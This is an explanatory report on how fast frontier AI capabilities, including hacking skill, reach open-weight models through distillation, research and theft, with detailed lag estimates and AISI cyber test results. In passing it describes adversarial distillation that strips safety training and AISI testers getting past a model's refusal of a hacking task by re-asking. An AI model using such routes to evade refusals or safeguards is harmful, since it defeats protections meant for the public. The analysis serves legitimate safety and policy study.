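# Forecasting how quickly frontier AI capabilities spread through distillation

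## What does it mean for a frontier capability to spread, and what part does distillation play?

When one developer trains an AI model with an ability no earlier model had, other developers usually reach the same ability later, and one of them may eventually publish a model with that ability that anyone can download. The delay matters most for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a pathogen. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can shorten the delay.

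### Closed and open-weight models

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any publicly known model has reached by a given date. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, which can monitor and refuse their requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and code. The weights matter most for the spread of a capability because anyone who has them can run and retrain the model without that data or code.

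A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023, and the strongest have consistently been closed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what the developer of a closed model can do about misuse: detect it, improve the safeguards, cut off a user, or withdraw the model. The developer loses these options once the weights are public, because people can copy them and run the model on private machines. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

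### How distillation works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build a large language model. In pre-training, the model gains broad knowledge by processing a vast amount of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

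Distillation is older than today's language models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, wanted to squeeze a large, slow model into a small one that was cheap to run. Their models were classifiers, which compute a raw score z for every possible label and turn the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

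The temperature, T, is normally 1. Suppose a large model looks at a photograph of a BMW and produces scores of 10 for "BMW", 2 for "garbage truck" and −6 for "carrot" (the labels come from Hinton and colleagues, but the scores are invented). At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.9997, 0.0003 and 0.0000001. The two tiny probabilities contain nearly everything the large model has learned about which things resemble each other, but they are so small that they have almost no effect on training. At T = 8 the same scores give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The small model, called the student, trains to reproduce these softened probabilities at the same temperature and is then used at T = 1.

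On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also learned from the large network's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training material. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, using what it had learned from the large network's probabilities on images of other digits, after they adjusted one parameter to correct a general bias against answering "3". They tuned that correction on the test set itself, which inflates the result.

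A language model does the same thing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training reduces as

loss = −Σₐ q(a | c) log π(a | c)

where c is the text so far, a runs over every possible next token, and q and π are the probabilities that teacher and student give it. The loss is lowest when the two distributions agree. Computing it takes the teacher's full probabilities, which a company has for its own models and an outsider querying a closed model generally does not.

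Outsiders therefore use a cruder form, which Kim and Rush (2016) developed for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher, had it generate an output for each training input, and then trained the student on those outputs as if they were correct answers. Only text passes from one model to the other. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the black-box setting and describes the typical method as supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. In practice, a developer collects prompts, sends them to the service, throws out bad answers and fine-tunes on the rest. Some researchers, including Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), consider "distillation" an inaccurate name for this practice, but it is still widely used.

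Copying finished answers has a known weakness. A student that takes a wrong turn halfway through a proof is then in a position that no teacher answer ever passed through, so nothing in its training covers what to do next. Song and Zheng cite an older result on imitation, under which small errors can in the worst case add up with the square of the length of the task. The remedy is on-policy distillation: the student writes its own attempt and the teacher supplies guidance along it. With a closed teacher this can mean asking it again and again to score the student's work, which *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes as effective but expensive. A cheaper variant trains a separate critic model to tell student from teacher and uses its verdicts as rewards, so that the developer can reuse one batch of teacher answers. ("Adversarial" in that title refers to the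 contest between student and critic, and has nothing to do with breaking a provider's rules.)

A strong model can also help train someone else's model by writing problems and worked solutions from scratch, discarding or rewriting poor entries in a dataset, labelling images, and grading or criticising another model's answers. In each case the closed model's judgement shapes the student through the data, even where the student never imitates its answers. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

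Distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it cannot directly advance the frontier, though it can speed the spread of capabilities, even from closed models. A student may also be too small or too weak to benefit from a very strong teacher, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) said that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of its own training but cannot "steal" a model wholesale. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board.

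### Copying the skill without the safeguards

Most distillation is unremarkable, as when Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes such authorized uses from adversarial distillation, in which someone trains on a closed model's outputs covertly or against its terms. Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of doing this through more than 24,000 accounts. According to the Forum, people who do this especially want the model's step-by-step reasoning, which companies usually hide, and they target skills in mathematics and science, autonomous coding, reading images and diagrams, and general problem-solving. How much they gain depends on how many outputs they can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

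The Forum mainly worries that the student acquires the skill but little or none of the safety training. The brief reports no experiments, and the Forum's members sell the models in question, so the claim needs independent support. The mechanism is plausible. Part of what makes a closed service safe lies outside the model, in filters, monitoring and account bans, and the student can't learn these from the model's answers. The model itself also refuses dangerous requests, but those refusals appear only when somebody makes such a request. A developer who collects a million answers to programming questions will get very few refusals and can delete those.

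Experiments mostly support this, with complications. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) goes further than the Forum. It reports that, across several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful but also weakened their existing safety training. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and relied on automated judges. In *DART* (2026), a study of when questions about demographic groups call for different treatment, the student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the constraints that kept the teacher's outputs safe. The *DART* researchers hypothesize that distillation may transfer explicit task knowledge but lose implicit habits.

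*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports more mixed results. Compared with ordinary instruction-trained models, distilled models were only slightly more toxic on harmless prompts (20.3% of outputs against 17.7%) but about twice as likely to produce stereotypes (10.5% against 4.9%). In one privacy test, they leaked far less (49.7% against 96.5%). *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on the finding that a student can pick up a teacher's hidden dispositions from data with no visible connection to them. The usual evaluations can miss this because they check only whether the student learned the skill.

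Whether a student inherits its teacher's caution matters less when the student's weights are open than when they stay closed and users cannot retrain it. AISI notes that anyone holding the weights can often undo refusal training easily. When DeepSeek's open V4-Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

### Other routes

A developer behind the frontier can also do its own research. Ho thinks this is the only way for a lab with less computing power to overtake the leaders, since copying them can at best let it catch up.

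Methods spread more easily than models. Companies publish some of them, researchers gossip, and outsiders reconstruct others from bits of public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. Ho suggests that this happens partly because news that something is possible persuades others to work on it. Toner testified that the secret behind an advance may be a sentence or two long, and that it often leaves a company when an employee changes jobs.

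Stealing a model's weights transfers the whole capability at once, with no training required. A leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes. The cases in Toner's testimony involve the ingredients of models rather than their weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its methods. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers seized four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data.

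Followers can also buy, smuggle or make more chips, or rent them through the cloud. More chips speed up every other route except theft, because research and distillation both end in a training run.

### The chain of dates

A forecast has to estimate the time between a capability's first appearance and the day anyone can have it. Several events happen in between, and outsiders can observe some of them much better than others.

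| Date | What happens | Can outsiders date it? |
|---|---|---|
| First reached | A model inside a lab attains the capability | Rarely, unless the developer discloses it |
| Limited release | Selected customers or testers get access | Usually, if the developer announces it |
| General release | Anyone can sign up and query the closed model | Yes, to the day |
| Matched | Another developer's model attains the capability | Only as precisely as tests allow |
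| Weights published | Anyone can download a model that has the capability | Yes, to the day |
| Cheap hardware | Such a model runs on a computer one person can afford | Roughly, from tests of small models |

The proliferation window is the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes available in a form no provider controls. On this chain, it normally runs from "first reached" to "weights published", but it would end early if a thief put stolen weights online.

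The start of this window is the hardest date to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little the public and policymakers know about systems that companies use only internally. Analysts therefore tend to measure from release, which makes the window look shorter than it was. If a lab reached a capability in January, released the model in April and an open-weight equivalent appeared in October, the window lasted nine months, but an analyst using public records would count six. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI has measured this shorter interval at an average of four months since January 2026.

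The date when one model matches another depends on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was level with a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and with one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. The date when a model's weights are published is easy to record, but it is hard to predict because it depends on the company's decisions. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, and Meta later backed away from that policy, while Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. Companies also sometimes release a model before its weights. In July 2026 AISI was still waiting for the weights of Kimi K3, whose developer had promised them for the end of the month.

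Epoch AI found in August 2025 that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. It warned that the real delay may be longer because small models are often tuned to the benchmarks. Being able to run a model on cheap hardware matters less to an attacker with some money. AISI estimates that one of its long attack simulations cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at list prices. But an attacker who owns the machine avoids a hosting company that might have noticed the misuse.

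In this chain, distillation can begin only at limited or general release, because outsiders cannot train on a model's answers until they can query it, directly or through someone with access. The capability can begin to spread well before then through independent research, a departing employee or a hacker.

### What the window is for

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner gives a reason to care about the length of the window before a capability spreads, even if nobody can keep it open for good. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner replies that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls steeply. Work that needed a world-class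 computing cluster can often be done on a gaming computer within a couple of years. Controls on large clusters can therefore slow a rival who wants to reach the frontier, but a terrorist needs only a fixed level of ability, however old. Toner compares this to a world where building a bomb took less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everybody with a plot of land.

Toner would instead treat the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner's examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. A year earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made the related argument that as the number of developers grows, it becomes less feasible to control who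 has a capability and more important to reduce the harm from a given level of diffusion.

The buffer and the proliferation window may begin at different times. Toner's buffer begins once people can clearly forecast a capability, which may happen before any model has it. Delaying wide availability or forecasting the capability sooner would therefore lengthen the buffer. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its own models as on the cusp of doing so.

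The idea has weak points, and Toner concedes several. The buffer may be too short for work as slow as overhauling the security of power grids, or several threats may arrive at once. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. The argument also concerns misuse by people and is of little help against AI systems that escape human control.

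AISI takes a similar view of the lag in cybersecurity, calling it preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems. The months when a lab keeps a capability unannounced and internal add to the lag but don't help outside defenders prepare, because they don't have access to it.

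## How far do open-weight models trail the closed frontier?

Since October 2025, analysts have estimated that open-weight models trail the closed frontier in general ability by anywhere from five weeks to ten months. Their estimates differ even for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, was two months behind on some tests and eight on others. The estimates vary partly because analysts use different tests and partly because they convert scores into months differently.

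### Looking backward and looking forward

Suppose closed models first score 110 on some scale on 1 March and 130 on 1 July, and the best open-weight model on 1 July scores 110. The backward-looking lag is the time since closed models first reached the best open-weight model's current score, which on 1 July is four months. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open-weight model reaches the closed models' current best score. If the first open-weight model to score 130 appears the following March, the forward-looking lag on 1 July was eight months, though nobody could have known that in July.

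Anyone preparing for a capability that has just appeared needs to know the forward-looking lag. Almost all available figures give the backward-looking lag instead, because calculating it requires no forecast.

Averaging only the lags that have already ended underestimates the average lag, because short lags finish and enter the average while long ones are still running. Suppose that in the same example open-weight models took three months to reach a score of 100. At the end of December an analyst would have two finished lags, of three and four months, which average three and a half. The score of 130 is left out because no open-weight model has matched it, although its lag has already reached six months and will end at eight. Including its full eight months would raise the average to five.

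Analysts can avoid this bias by dating each lag by the open-weight release that ended it, or by measuring, for each day, how long ago the frontier was at the level open-weight models have reached. They can then compare today's figure fairly with last year's, but the figure is still backward-looking.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that merges many benchmark results into one capability score per model. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope s, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. A model of capability C should then score

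1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D)))

and a computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the observed scores at once. A model need not have taken every test, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test should count.

In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones at each ECI level both had reached since January 2023. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Open-weight models trailed by 7 ECI points on average, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch counted a model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, caught up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. The lag varied a great deal, and for a while in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

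This method leaves out the many levels that no open-weight model had yet matched, which biases the estimate downward, as described above. For example, according to Epoch AI, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's April 2025 model, o3, by the end of that year. The estimate could also be too high, because Epoch had not yet scored several of the newest open-weight models.

Epoch AI changed its method for the May 2026 estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 ECI points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. Because the method changed, the increase from the earlier estimate of three months is poor evidence that the lag grew.

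Epoch AI also compared Chinese with American models day by day from 2023 to December 2025, and found an average lag of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, but the average is well above three months for several reasons. Epoch used a stricter rule here, treating models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. Llama, which kept open-weight models near the frontier in 2024, is American, so it doesn't count toward the Chinese figure. And a daily average gives a lot of weight to long waits, such as the 14 months before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

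A much narrower test gives a similar figure. Epoch AI tested models' visual and spatial reasoning about IKEA assembly, using 60 photos from three furniture builds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, reports that the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Few developers probably had much reason to tune a model for furniture assembly, which makes this result more informative than its narrow subject suggests. The same page puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

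### From points to months

Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had advanced by an average of about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of nearly seven months (8/14 of a year), but Epoch's own figure for the same gap is four months.

One model shows how both can be right. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026. In Epoch AI's data it scored 149.9, practically the same as the 150.0 of GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025. The best closed model on that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7. Three reasonable ways of counting give three different lags:

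| Way of counting | Calculation | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Since the frontier first reached GLM-5.1's level | From GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 | 8.0 months |
| Gap in points at the average pace | 7.8 points at 14 a year | 6.7 months |
| Since the frontier last stood at GLM-5.1's level | From 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 months |

They differ because the frontier moves in steps. It stayed near 150 from August to mid-November, jumped three and a half points with Gemini 3 Pro, and climbed another four by March. From the end of the flat stretch, the frontier gained nearly eight points in under five months, a pace of about 20 a year, but measured from August the pace was about 12. Because the frontier rises unevenly, an average pace doesn't accurately convert points into months.

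Epoch's May method measures the lag from the end of the flat stretch, and its rule for ties shortens the lag further. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index to allow for uncertainty in the scores. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if its actual score was lower. When Epoch instead required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The tie rule therefore accounts for about two of the three missing months, and the uneven frontier can account for the rest.

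Since the proliferation window starts with the first closed model to reach a level, four months is a low estimate of it.

### Why a lag grows between releases

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Raschka chose this index because the tests in the company's better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version.

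Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so it was 64 days behind. This kind of backward-looking lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. Nobody published a better open-weight model over the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days. It would have been the same even if no closed lab had released anything that month.

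A lag measured on release day is shorter than one averaged over time, because the lag grows by a day each day until the next release. If a model is L days behind at release and its successor comes R days later, the average lag over that interval is L + R/2. For Kimi K3.1 Pro's first 29 days, that is 64 + 14.5, or about 79 days. Epoch AI's figures are averages over days, so they are comparable with Raschka's release-day numbers only after an adjustment.

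Amazon released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December. It scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. Ergo did not reduce the overall lag, because the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro already scored higher.

Raschka's dates also show how much the two kinds of lag can differ. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model on Raschka's list to beat it, came out 148 days later. The forward-looking lag on 9 June was therefore at most 148 days, since a model missing from the list may have beaten Fable 5 sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag at release was 64 days. A new open-weight model usually passes several capability levels at once, and the backward-looking lag at release covers only the highest, which closed models reached most recently, so it leaves out the longer lags for the lower levels.

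*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights on 4 November. Outsiders could therefore already measure the model's capabilities for 12 of the 64 days.

### Do open-weight models look better on public tests?

American AI leaders and policymakers had long taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then in July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces).

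scaling01 measured Kimi K3 on two scales. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index it was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind the American frontier. The two ends of that range come from the closed models with the nearest scores above and below it. On a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, the same method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 prefers the ECI because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which in scaling01's view makes it a measure of everyday usefulness. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar slant. Vision and agent tests made up 24 of them, and none covered long documents or serious mathematics.

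The US government has made its own estimates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. To place DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI rescales θ so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. These scores imply success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5 on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. Overall, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

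On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own technical report, the same model looked about level with closed models that were only two months old. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 90% against 91%. The gap was wider on two tests that were not fully public. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% against 60% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of abstract puzzles.

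CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, so its precautions matter. It committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

Two months later CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would have made it at most two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. On PortBench it scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

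yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, dated the same two models with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found much shorter lags:

| Open-weight model | On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | On the ECI or CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | about 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | about 6 months (CAISI) |
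| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months (scaling01) |

A larger comparison from 2026 covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It divides each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each step. This gives about 110 lags, each dated by the open-weight model's release. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

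The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to tests they can see, or let test questions slip into the training data. Epoch AI thinks its own figure may be too low for this reason. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. But Lambert calls it naive to attribute their standing to that alone. Lambert has found the models strong but a little less robust, for example in long sessions, and expects them to struggle more in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the training data is private and there are hardly any good tests yet.

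Some of the difference between private and public tests may be a measurement artefact. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open-weight ones, so a lucky high score is more likely to come from a closed model, and the lag is then measured from too early a date. A few of the private tests have also partly leaked to closed labs. All of these problems would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. The CAISI results are harder to explain away, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own rented servers and still found lags of six and eight months.

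### What happens when the tests change

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in late October 2026. The new version has more real software engineering, scientific research tasks and difficult reasoning, and more of its tests are private. Just before the revision, Franzen had reported Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early December, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026) found that the same Kimi model, which had ranked fourth under the previous version, was in twelfth place with 47 points, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

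New closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra had also joined the list, so the change of tests does not explain the whole fall. 祁 considers the revision reasonable, because what matters now is whether a model can work alone for a long time on complicated problems. The fall also fits the table above, where open-weight models do worse on less familiar tests.

People who revise an index choose tests that separate the best current models, and those are the tests on which closed labs have just pulled ahead. A new index will therefore tend to show a wide gap that narrows as open-weight models catch up. Nobody can convert a fall in rank into a lag in months without running the older closed models on the new tests. yaroslavvb applied one version of the old index to every model back to 2023, but the scores for the early models were noisy because those models could do almost none of the tasks.

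### Closed models that nobody outside can use

All these estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model came out. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. Fable 5, which became publicly available on 9 June, was about equally capable, with an ECI of 160 against an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview.

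A count from Fable 5's release therefore starts 105 days late. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 on the Progress Index 148 days after that release, so the delay counted from February was 253 days, or more than eight months. This figure is rough, since the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April.

Judging by two cases, such delays cannot explain why open-weight models seem to be catching up faster in 2026, although American labs now spend longer on safety testing before a release. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out that long delays are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release in 2023. Even if Mythos finished training in mid-February, Fable 5 was released only 114 days later.

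### Has the lag shrunk since DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek published R1, its first well-known reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and many people concluded that open-weight models had nearly caught up. The evidence since then is mixed.

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and ran tests typical of each to measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model. They conclude that this time halves with each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated R1 in May 2025, and 4.8 months in the agent era, from Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

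Three eras give only two halvings of the lag, and the second depends on debatable choices. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 in Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2. The reasoning-era lag, from which the second halving is measured, is just as uncertain. Raschka puts the original R1 130 days behind, and o1-preview came out exactly 130 days before R1. If R1 had already caught up with o1-preview by January, the lag was 4.3 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era, so it did not halve. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 in Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

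yaroslavvb's series falls from a peak of 9.8 months to between 2 and 3.5 in 2026. But the peak belongs to DeepSeek V3, which came out in December 2024, only a month before R1. Someone who starts the clock at V3 sees a steep fall, and someone who starts at R1 sees much less of one. Raschka's release-day lags for the leading Chinese models do shrink after R1, from 130 days to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those are three hand-picked releases, and Amazon's Ergo, at 175 days, would spoil the line.

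In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was smallest around R1's release and has since grown on both the public and the private tests. The two groups share no benchmarks, so tuning to particular tests can't easily explain why both show this pattern. On the ECI, scaling01 found no sign of Chinese models converging on the American frontier.

The lag has probably stayed about the same since R1. It looks shorter on the indexes that developers watch most closely, but steady or longer on broader and less familiar tests. It is four to six months on the ECI and roughly six to ten months on private tests.

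Even if the backward-looking lag has been steady, the next wait could be longer. In July 2026 scaling01 extended each lab's trend on the ECI to estimate when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been gaining 25 points a year, Z.ai 16 and Moonshot 14. The trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reached Mythos Preview's 161 points in the last days of December 2026, nearly nine months after Anthropic announced the model. A line through all the leading Chinese models reached that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, which is about twice the backward-looking lag that scaling01 measured for Kimi K3 on the same scale. The forecast rests on straight lines through a handful of releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro's November score against Fable 5 suggests the forecast may be somewhat pessimistic about Moonshot, although that score comes from a different index.

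## How long is the lag for dangerous capabilities?

A model's lag in one dangerous skill can differ from its lag in general ability. In July 2026, CAISI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was about six months behind closed models overall but only about four months behind in hacking. Anyone who used the overall figure to plan for hacking would have overestimated the lag by about two months.

### Why a general score can mislead

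A general index averages many skills, and a developer can train one of them much harder than the rest. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which followed GLM-5.2 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to improve at finding vulnerabilities. Such training can make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its score on an index in which security tests count for little.

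Averages also don't show how much long tasks depend on reliability. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, a model has the same chance of success at each, and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds 93% of the time per step finishes about one attempt in ten (0.93³² ≈ 0.10), while one that succeeds 99% of the time finishes about seven in ten, even though the two would look nearly equal on short tests.

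Safety policy mostly concerns whether a model has crossed a threshold of concern, the level of a skill at which serious harm becomes much easier to cause. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes how AI companies use these thresholds as if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed one, the company applies safeguards it chose in advance, such as limiting access to verified customers. Nearly all published policies set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help that lets them make known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it.

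It is harder to tell when a model crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities than when it reached a given score. Companies sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold because they cannot show that it hasn't, and Zhang quotes a February 2026 warning from Anthropic that ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Evaluators therefore mostly compare scores, which shows when an open-weight model matched a closed one but not whether either is dangerous.

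### The AI Security Institute's hacking tests

AISI first published a measurement of the hacking lag in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most likely leaders among open-weight models, on short tasks and long simulated attacks.

The short tasks covered finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI used 70 tasks from its set of 96 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It graded the tasks by the person who could typically solve them:

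| Level | Typical solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The comparison at the top level is coarse because there were only eight expert tasks.

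For the long attack, AISI's experts built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". Starting from a foothold inside the network, an attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

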